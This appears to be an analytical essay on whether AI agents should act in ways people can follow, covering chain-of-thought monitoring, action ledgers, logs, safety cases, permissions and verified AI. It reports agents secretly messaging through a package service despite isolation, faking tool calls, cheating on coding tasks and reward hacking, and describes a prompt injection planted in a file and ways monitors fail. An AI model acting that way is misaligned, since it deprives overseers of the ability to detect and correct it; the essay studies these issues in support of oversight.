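In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls himself an accelerationist but accepts that developers will have to give up some capability so that humans stay in control. Suleyman called this "a very tough tradeoff", since people have always developed and released technology without such restraint. According to Albergotti, Suleyman also thinks people must be able to control AI in language they understand. Models compute with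 vectors, long columns of numbers that humans can't use to communicate.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, wants AI that works on particular problems, mostly within one domain, and with real limits on its autonomy. He puts avoiding harm before acceleration. His example is a medical system that solved 85% of a journal's published diagnostic puzzles, while doctors solve about 20% at most. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and concludes that companies and governments have to coordinate.

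Suleyman's position overlaps with step 5 but isn't the same, since an agent could take orders and report back in plain English and still do something nobody expected. Limiting systems to one domain also avoids the argument from generality rather than answering it, because a narrow system meets fewer untested situations. In his medical example, the system is narrower but apparently no less accurate.

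Albergotti doubts that AI can be both powerful and predictable, and calls unpredictability a feature of today's most advanced models. He also thinks Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, in which case the added reliability would make up for some of the lost capability. At the other extreme, he quotes a manifesto from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claims that slowing AI leads to deaths. Someone who believes that will be willing to give up much less for understandability.

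In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news site's summary, the first check would be how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't set a passing mark.

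### Beliefs, desires and language agents

This drawback would matter less if agents built on language models were understandable anyway. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue roughly this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They have in mind agents from 2023, such as the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. A program stored each character's goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences, and repeatedly prompted a language model for the character's next action. One character, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running for local office and spent it asking neighbours for votes.

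People predict each other's behaviour from beliefs and desires, and they can predict Sam's the same way. If he wants to win and believes that his neighbours vote, he will probably talk to them. The argument doesn't depend on whether he really has beliefs, as long as he acts as if he did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast Sam with AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a famous match looked like a blunder to live commentators but turned out to be decisive.

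They also think that stating a goal in plain words avoids many training mistakes. Researchers once tried to teach a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent told to stack the bricks wouldn't treat flipping one as stacking.

To estimate what this is worth, they start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's figures for the chance that people lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results. Carlsmith multiplies four probabilities:

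0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The estimate of existential risk depends on the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first three, which reduces the total risk to 0.05% on one set of assumptions and 1.9% on a more cautious one. Only the third reduction comes from people being able to read an agent's plans and stop it. The other two come mainly from goals being easier to specify. If only the third chance is lowered, the total risk falls from about 10% to 1% if readable plans reduce that chance tenfold, or to 5% if they halve it. The tenfold and twofold reductions are illustrative and don't come from experiments.

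How much of this applies to later agents depends on several features of the 2023 design:

- **Readable goals and memory.** The program kept these as sentences and fed them back to the model. Today's harnesses also keep a text history, but an agent can store information elsewhere. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents wrote files to an internal software-package service and used it as a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.
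- **A model that doesn't know it is running an agent.** Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that such a model would have no reason to mislead anyone. A current model sees the result of every action, so it has plenty of evidence that it is running one.
- **Fixed weights.** If the model's internal parameters don't change during use, a secret long-term plan has to be written down somewhere. This helps only if overseers look in the right place.
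- **Little reward-based training.** They recommended language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers now train reasoning models in just this way, rewarding final answers and so shaping the reasoning indirectly. The Lego problem can then return through training, even if the user's request is perfectly clear.

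The argument also holds only if the agent's written reasons are its real ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of experiments in which models gave misleading reasons after a biased prompt, but could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to look nice, since monitoring fails if an agent's stated thoughts diverge from its actions.

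Even where all this holds, beliefs and desires explain an agent's behaviour better than they predict it. Suppose the storage agent wants to lower the bill and believes that nobody opens the old files. All three plans fit this goal and belief, so the finance manager still can't tell whether the agent will archive the files or delete them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test their view on an agent that runs a deep-sea mining submersible, out of contact with its overseers, and discovers an unknown intelligent species. They accept that the agent might dangerously carry on mining, but they expect it to behave interpretably because it would still write down its reasons. But nobody could read those reasons until afterwards, or stop the agent in the meantime.

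### Other reasons to want ordinary behaviour

When an agent's normal behaviour is easy to follow, abnormal behaviour stands out. Suppose an operator reviews every odd-looking run out of 100,000, of which 100 are harmful and 90 of those look odd. If a fifth of the harmless runs also look odd, the operator has to review about 20,000 runs, or more than 220 for each harmful one found. If only 1% of the harmless runs look odd, the operator reviews about 12 for each harmful one found. OpenAI had a similar problem with its monitor, which it deliberately made cautious at first and has been adjusting to interrupt less often. The benefit disappears if harmful runs look ordinary too, as a plan to delete files might.

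Other people and programs also have to work alongside the agent. If the agent moves 40,000 files, a nightly backup program that looks for them in their old location will fail, and an explanation of the move won't prevent that. A colleague could use the explanation, but only if somebody sends it to her. Predictable behaviour is more useful here than a good explanation afterwards, and an agent that keeps to the office's usual folders and hours may need no special coordination.

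A third reason is that understandable behaviour makes it easier to assign responsibility after harm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that investigators detect hiring discrimination and police misuse of force partly by asking people to explain what they did. With agents, investigators also have to ask who could have foreseen the outcome. If the storage agent follows an expected procedure and deletes a contract, the manager who approved the procedure shares the blame. If it does something nobody could have anticipated, blaming her makes little sense, and investigators look instead to the developer or whoever set the permissions. Even a good record of what happened can't show whether she should have foreseen it.

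### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to argue formally that a system is safe enough. A safety case starts with a specific claim about a system in a specific use, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Full safety cases for frontier AI are still an aspiration because new abilities bring complexity that is hard to anticipate.

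For the storage agent, the main claim might be that it won't permanently destroy files the company needs. That could rest on four smaller claims: the agent can delete files only through the retention setting, deletion always takes 30 days, someone will notice a bad change within that time, and the IT department can reverse it. Permission settings and technical tests can support all of these except the claim that someone will notice, which understandable behaviour could help support. To test that claim, the company could plant 100 bad changes among the agent's ordinary work and count how many its staff catch before day 30. If they caught 95, that would be usable evidence, at least for the kinds of mistake in the trial.

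*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) bases a safety case on readable reasoning. A developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't reason in text, and then that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability the reasoning makes possible. A parallel case for behaviour would have to show that the agent can't do serious harm in a few ordinary-looking steps, and that people would notice any longer route in time. The first part is hard to establish for a general agent, because it could do serious harm in a single step, such as changing a retention setting.

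OpenAI's current process has a related but narrower test. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release, a safety review covers the model and its safeguards. The company also evaluates how easy the model is to monitor, and counts a model that writes out an intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't. This evaluation measures whether the model's reasoning reveals a problem, so a model could pass while acting in ways no user would expect.

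Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders can't yet confirm that the system a lab tested is the one people are using, or that a test transcript is complete. If people could follow an agent's behaviour in the software they share with it, they would have at least some evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

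## The view that readable records and reasoning are enough

On the middle view, an agent may act in whatever way works, as long as an overseer can read its reasoning and a record of its actions. People who hold this view accept most of the safety argument for understandable behaviour, including the need for oversight, but they reject its unstated premise that records and reasoning are not dependable enough.

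The stronger view would rule out the script that archives 40,000 old files if the finance manager can't follow it. The agent would have to move the files one at a time or find another plan that she can follow. On the middle view, the agent can run the script straight away, provided the harness saves the script, a list of the files it moved, their original locations and the agent's reasons for choosing them. Someone in the IT department can check these records later and use the list to put back any file that shouldn't have been moved.

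The script may leave a record that is easier to check afterwards, even though moving the files one by one is easier to watch. Moving them one by one produces 40,000 log entries, which would take 22 hours to read at two seconds each, as long as the job itself. A programmer might read a 30-line script in five minutes, and any mistake in how it selects files would be in one of those lines. But the check happens only after the files have moved, and the finance manager has to rely on someone else to do it.

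### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. One is legibility, which is meant to help users notice mistakes and intervene.

The company that runs the agent would therefore show users the agent's chain of thought. It could also show them everything the agent receives from tools and other agents, which would help them notice an outsider trying to manipulate it. For example, one of the old files might contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to email the whole folder to an outside address. A user who saw only the agent's actions would find an odd email, but one who also saw its inputs could find out what prompted it.

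Users would also get a record of the agent's actions, which Shavit and colleagues call a ledger. Keeping a ledger slows an agent down less than requiring it to ask for approval, so a ledger can cover many more actions. But users see the ledger only after the agent has acted, so Shavit and colleagues think the actions users review this way should be easier to reverse than those they approve in advance. Approval is for decisions too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. Whether users are approving an action or reviewing it later, they may need to see the agent's reasoning next to it.

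By this rule, the script goes in the ledger and an immediate deletion needs approval. The change to the retention setting, which deletes the files in 30 days, is harder to classify. If the IT department reads the ledger every week, it can reverse the change in time, so a ledger entry is enough. If it reads the ledger every quarter, the files may be gone before anyone looks, so the change needs approval. Whether an action is reversible in practice depends on how often somebody checks, which the agent may not know.

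Shavit and colleagues saw weaknesses in their own proposals. Models sometimes don't rely on their written reasoning, so reading it can give users a false sense of security. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve this, because it is likely to make up reasons. They also left open whether companies should have to show users the reasoning at all, and whether all of an agent's reasoning, including its messages to other agents, should have to be in natural language so that people can audit it. A natural-language rule would matter most for large groups of agents, where much of the plan may exist only in messages. But they thought future systems might perform better by reasoning in compressed forms that people can't read.

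### What became of the proposals

OpenAI later hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says the main aim was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it in training. If customers can read the reasoning, a company has a motive to train it to look acceptable, which undermines monitoring. A secondary aim was to stop others from training their own models on the reasoning. That leaves the developer's staff and monitoring programs as the main readers, plus some auditors, such as METR. Shavit and colleagues had wanted people like the finance manager to read it too.

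Frameworks for building agents already logged some actions when Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied ways to make agents more visible. A later paper, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), recommends which records developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. To explain such a case, an investigator may need to know which tools the agent used as well as what it wrote in its reasoning.

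Shavit and colleagues expected that users wouldn't have time to read everything, and suggested that a second AI system could monitor the first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the company now does this whenever customers use Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

The progress OpenAI reports on irreversible actions is in the model's own behaviour. In realistic tests, Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorized transactions or cause data loss. Harmful actions should therefore be rarer, but human approval would be needed for exactly the cases in which the model's restraint fails.

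### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

A ledger for the user doesn't help the colleague in the legal department whose contracts are among the old files. Chan and colleagues assess three measures that could also give other people and companies information about an agent.

An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. When the storage agent asks the service to move a file, the request could carry a label. The folder's history could show that an agent had acted for the finance manager, so the colleague would at least know whom to ask. The label could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, permissions and past incidents. Banks or storage services could turn away agents that lack the guarantees they require.

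Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen and stopping bad ones. It works best for clear rules, because a program has to decide immediately. For example, a storage service could pause any deletion of more than 1,000 files until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. This monitoring doesn't require storing what the agent did. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a log of the conversation.

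Activity logs are for investigating harm that nobody recognizes at the time, so they may have to be kept for years, but some customers don't want that. Chan and colleagues note that cloud companies promised certain business customers not to log their use of language models, and that under Google's promise the logs lasted 72 hours. If the only record of the retention change were deleted after 72 hours, the colleague who noticed on day 31 that her contracts were missing could not find out what had happened to them.

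Identifiers and logs can also reveal a great deal about users. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and bank account, its records cover much of that person's life, and governments or the company that runs the agent could use them for surveillance. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting less data on low-risk agents, removing names where possible, and giving investigators identifiable records only if they can show a compelling need. The stronger view has an advantage on privacy, because a colleague who can follow an agent's work in a shared folder doesn't need anyone to keep records on the agent's user.

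The measures could also concentrate power, especially if they extend to people who run agents themselves, on their own or rented computers. Cloud companies could monitor their customers' computing, but so few companies dominate the market that Chan and colleagues liken this to monitoring much of society. Banks and websites could instead accept only agents from certified suppliers, but users might then have to choose one of those suppliers even if it logged far too much or served them badly. Milder options include making identifiers free and open, limiting the requirement to dangerous services, and reducing legal liability for users who comply. Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption. Chan's summary of the work, *Visibility into AI Agents*, adds that information doesn't reduce risk unless somebody can act on it, and that delays could be harmful.

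### Why people can read the reasoning

The middle view depends heavily on being able to read an agent's reasoning, because a list of actions often doesn't show what the agent is trying to do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations argue that readable reasoning is valuable but fragile.

The main argument for this view is based on how language models work. A model passes text through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the one before, and then produces a word or part of a word. Suppose the stack has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A task that needs 1,000 steps in sequence won't fit in one pass, so the model has to use its chain of thought as memory, writing down intermediate results and feeding them back in at the start of the stack. Models tend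 to write these notes in ordinary language because they first learn from human writing. So for hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear in text, and by default people can understand it.

Models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it, which is less reliable but still useful. Misbehaving models have written "Let's hack", or noted that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively catch a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning.

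Some evidence also comes from real incidents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post that collects researchers' reactions to the model, quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chain of thought.

The best reason to think that the middle view keeps most of the safety benefit is that written reasoning can reveal a harmful action before the agent takes it. If the storage agent writes that it will delete the files because nobody opens them, an overseer or a monitoring program can stop it, and the agent never has to choose a slower plan. But changing a retention setting takes very little reasoning, so the agent can do it without writing down why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that some dangerous actions may also need no written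 reasoning.

The paper also describes several ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does not specifically reward a model for keeping its notes in good English. Training the reasoning to look good is also a risk. Developers could adopt designs in which a model reasons in long lists of numbers and may never need to write anything. The paper asks developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and use them in decisions, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. It makes no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning, because showing it could create the same pressure that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

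### What developers have promised

OpenAI has adopted much of this. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for the company in 2026, refer to its ongoing commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its leading models. They also promise that its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, will report how well a model can control its own chain of thought. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's discussion of monitorability in their own system cards. A developer can break a promise about training by accident. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had unintentionally put pressure on its models' reasoning.

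Despite these promises, monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Pachocki says that newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. That training may shape the messages to look good, so requiring agents to communicate in natural language would make their messages readable but not necessarily informative.

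Astra's system card, as quoted in the forum post, says OpenAI won't accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The post calls this promise vague and urges OpenAI to name the limit. Training might help reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicitly training models to be monitorable improved results across several settings, including for models whose monitorability had already declined. But such training may conflict with a promise not to put direct pressure on the reasoning.

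Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House agreement in September 2026. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a self-regulatory plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. How much the auditors can learn will depend partly on which records and reasoning they get to read.

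### Whether reasoning must stay in words

The question about natural language became more pressing with recurrent depth, a technique in which a model runs the same text through its layers more than once before writing anything. Looping a stack of 100 layers twice would allow 200 steps between written notes instead of 100. After the news site The Information reported that Astra uses the technique, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability mainly to greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* says this probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because it is larger than earlier trends would suggest.

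Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how different designs affect monitoring. It covers models that loop in this way and agents that send each other latents (the numbers a model uses internally) instead of words. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wanted the leading developers to commit jointly to never training a frontier model that people can't monitor. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that a joint promise may be necessary because a company that keeps its models' reasoning in words could lose business to one that gets the same performance more cheaply without doing so.

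Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, opposes making readable reasoning a principle. He calls it "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop" for long-term safety and expects any strategy that depends on it to fail eventually. Shavit, a lead author of the 2023 white paper, replied that this is no reason to break something useful before there is a replacement. If Achiam is right about the long term, a rule that agents must keep action records should last longer than a rule that they must reason in words, because even an agent that reasons entirely in numbers has to send a command to delete a file, and that command can be recorded.

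### Complete logs and missing effects

A complete log can still be of little use to an overseer. An agent that writes 2,000 words before each of 100 actions leaves 200,000 words, which take about 13 hours to read. Chan and colleagues describe a harder case, an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. Each decision might look reasonable in the log, and a bias might appear only across many companies that use such agents.

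Defenders of the middle view can reply that nobody has to read everything. A monitoring program can pick out suspicious runs, and staff can read a random sample in full. If 1% of runs go wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reader still has to recognize the problem. But Shavit and colleagues point out that using the same model as agent and monitor can double the running cost, while a smaller monitor may miss things. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads the log. Monitors also can't recover information that the agent never wrote down.

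Agents can also have effects that don't appear in the log. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that isn't allowed to do something, so it emails a person to persuade them to do it instead. The log would show an ordinary email. They also worry that an agent could store information online and retrieve it in a later session, when the user assumes it is starting afresh. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they used a software-package service as a message board. According to Greenblatt, the agents in that incident also faked tool calls, so parts of the transcript were false. He thinks agents able to reason extensively without writing it down could have invented a much more elaborate story.

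Part of the remedy is to keep a second record where the agent can't edit it. A storage service can log the requests it receives, and the company can compare that log with the agent's. If the agent's log shows 40,000 files moved to the archive, and the service's log shows the same 40,000 plus 12 copied to an outside address, someone should investigate those 12, whatever reasons the agent gave. This works only for services that keep logs and share them, so a complete record requires restricting where the agent can go. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest strong network controls, so that agents can reach the outside world only through monitored channels.

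## The view that agents should be judged by results and limits

Some people would rely on measures such as network controls for most of an agent's safety, because these work whatever the agent is reasoning about. They would check the agent's results, restrict what it can change, and choose an agent with sound dispositions (settled tendencies, such as refusing to deceive its user). They don't think anyone needs to follow how it gets from the request to the result. If the storage bill falls and every file that anyone needs is still there, the finance manager can be satisfied even if the agent used a method she has never heard of.

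### Plans nobody would have thought of

The first argument for this view is that a very capable agent is valuable for finding better methods, not only for saving labour, and it could not find them if it only did what people expected. A rule that penalized plans according to how far they departed from people's expectations would exclude the most original ones first.

The clearest examples come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers that fully or partly solve 372 open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards a proof herself. The paper relies on a new kind of code with a recursive construction, which Moshkovitz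 called "some alien craziness". She thought a more natural code might also give a proof. An agent that had to work as she expected would have started with the natural code, and might not have found a proof.

Experts can also be wrong about the answer. The work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power ω (omega), the exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. An agent that shared their confidence would have kept searching for an algorithm that doesn't exist.

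People who favour a requirement reply that an agent can explain a plan its overseer wouldn't have thought of, so that she understands what it does and why it should work. Suppose the storage agent notices that half of the old files are copies of the same few email attachments, and replaces the copies with links to one original of each. The finance manager might never have thought of this, but the agent could explain it in a sentence. A rule that let agents explain their plans instead of conforming to expectations would allow it.

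Even the Unique Games proof became a little clearer when Moshkovitz asked Astra, OpenAI's model, to state what one central part of it achieves. Astra answered by combining claims from throughout the paper. A proof also has no effect until somebody uses it. An agent can search through ideas, however strange, since a rule about behaviour would matter only once the agent acted on somebody's files.

This reply still means losing some good plans. If a plan works for reasons too long or too strange for the overseer to understand, she has to either reject it or trust it without understanding. The size of the resulting performance loss is an empirical question, but the loss could well grow as agents become more capable.

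### Checking a result without following the steps

Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand by having a computer check it. In Lean, the most prominent program for this, someone writes the theorem in a formal language where every term has an exact definition, and supplies the proof as a series of steps. Lean checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The check is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or whether a reader would find it natural.

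In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made about quantum computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he believed the proof although he did not yet understand it.

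Aaronson's other reason, besides the Lean certificate, was that human experts had gone over the proof and understood it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August read it, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition. The computer checked the proof before people understood it, which is safe for a proof because nothing irreversible happens in between.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. One person reading a line every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would need 24 years to finish it. If mathematicians accepted only proofs that someone had followed line by line, they would have to reject this one.

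DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject this way of accepting results in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued against the formal verification of computer programs, reasoning that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing it. They now say that OpenAI's release separates solving a problem from understanding it, and that a flood of unreadable papers will exhaust mathematicians' limited attention. Their argument is a weak reason to doubt a Lean-checked theorem, because Lean's check doesn't use up anybody's attention, but it is more convincing about what people can do with the theorem afterwards. Aaronson similarly expects the new ideas to have practical uses once mathematicians understand them, unless people are happy to leave that work to AI as well.

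A person also has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A discussion of a much smaller result, *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, shows one way to check this. Someone had posted a machine-certified proof too ugly to write out in prose, and a reader pointed out that the AI might have proved something other than what the poster intended. The reader had already formalized the same conjecture independently, and the proof worked for that version too, with a little extra code.

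### Writing down what the manager wants

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, formulas built by adding and multiplying variables, here with each variable equal to 0 or 1. A variable's influence is how much the formula's value changes when the variable is flipped, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of x₃ is 0.01. The conjecture is that if the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the value and d is the polynomial's degree. Anyone who does the calculation gets the same answer, so a computer can check a proof of the conjecture.

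"Cut the storage bill" has no such definition. Suppose the finance manager tries to write one. She first requires the bill to fall by 20%, but the agent could do that by deleting all the old files. She adds that every file must still exist. The agent could then use an archive that takes two days to return a file, so she also requires that everyone who could open a file before can still open it within an hour.

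Those three conditions rule out a lot, and a program could test them on all 40,000 files without anyone knowing what the agent did. Researchers who tested an agent in Odoo caught its false reports of success this way. For routine office work, a few conditions like these may well be more reliable than a tired person watching files move.

This approach can miss effects that come later. The retention change would meet both conditions about the files on the day the agent made it, and break them only when it was too late to recover anything. A rehearsal on a copy of the files would catch a faulty script, but it would catch the retention change only if the rehearsal ran for a month or simulated one.

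### Limits on what an agent can do

A simpler way to prevent that loss is to deny the agent access to the retention setting. If it can move files but can't delete them, the finance manager has much less need to know which plan it chose. The limit holds whether or not anyone is watching, and even if the agent's reasoning is false or unreadable.

Permissions are also easier to prove things about than agents are. A storage account allows a fixed set of operations, so a program can check whether each one could destroy a file. Companies have begun to sell proofs about controls on agents. Disrupts' *AWS Greenlight brings mathematical proof to agentic AI controls*, a trade-news article drafted from Amazon's announcement, says that such a service from the company's cloud division will provide "mathematical certainty" over agents' behaviour. At most, such a proof shows that the agent can't break the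 rules somebody has written down.

Permission rules are easy to get wrong. On many systems, moving a file into a folder that has a file of the same name overwrites the existing file, so an agent without permission to delete can still destroy data. The company can keep tightening permissions, but that also blocks good plans, such as deleting files that really are worthless. Limits therefore also rule out some original plans, though because of the damage those plans could do rather than how odd they look.

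People who favour a requirement usually want limits as well. They doubt that limits are enough, because limits can fail, as OpenAI's did in July, and because an agent can do harm within them. For example, an agent that is forbidden to delete files could still move signed contracts to a folder that the legal department can't open. Their case gets stronger as an agent is given more permissions, and a general agent is most useful when it can reach most of a company's systems.

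### Guaranteed safe AI

A limit on the retention setting blocks every use of it, good or bad. A checker that could predict the consequences of each use could be more selective. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with a checker of this kind. Each would have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
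- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the storage agent, the world model would include the rule that the service deletes files when their retention period ends. The specification might require the chance of any file becoming unrecoverable to stay below 1 in 10,000. The verifier would reject the retention change on the first day, because the model predicts that the service will delete the files on day 30. It could still allow the change for files that have a backup.

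Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to understand the AI itself, because the guarantee holds if the verifier can establish that the AI's output meets the specification. They want the kind of assurance that engineers now have for bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε (epsilon) at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

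(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Long tasks, which people most want to stop watching, therefore need a very accurate model. People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of those actions, instead of predicting exactly what each person will do.

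Defenders of a requirement can point out that this proposal still depends on human understanding. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should ideally be interpretable, since people have to be able to trust it, and in one of their stronger versions human experts audit all of it. One possible specification they mention is that a system must be able to explain its actions. They also concede that specifications become harder to write as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Under this proposal, people would need to understand less about the agent and more about the world model and the specifications, which might be a good exchange if those stay fixed while the agent makes thousands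 of decisions.

Progress since 2024 has been greatest where the specification is exact. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a programme in this area, led by Dalrymple, with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes one part of the programme as a platform for formal world models, specifications and proof certificates. Another part was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for using AI under such guarantees, but ARIA cancelled it in a "strategic pivot". In an interview, ARIA (2025) said the platform would instead cover a wider range of uses, including software and hardware verification and auditable multi-agent systems. The programme has since moved towards applications, and ARIA expects to start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA still hopes for quantitative safety assurances in tasks such as balancing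 an energy grid, and for the use of AI without handing control to unexplainable "black boxes".

Companies are doing related work. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a software library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The old program served as the specification, so nobody had to write one. Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, is involved in another company, &Truth, which plans to use Lean to prove that AI-written software is correct. Tools like these might prove that the storage agent's script moves every file unopened for three years and changes nothing else, but they couldn't prove that nobody at the company will miss the files.

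### Motives that need not be human

Specifications and limits have gaps, so it matters what an agent will do when it finds one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that such a system would ruin the world if it became powerful enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange but denies that disaster follows.

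Carlsmith argues that if an AI is going to reshape the whole future according to its values, a small error in those values could be disastrous, because the AI will push them to extremes. But he says developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its motives then filter its possible actions, and they can be slightly wrong without letting through anything terrible.

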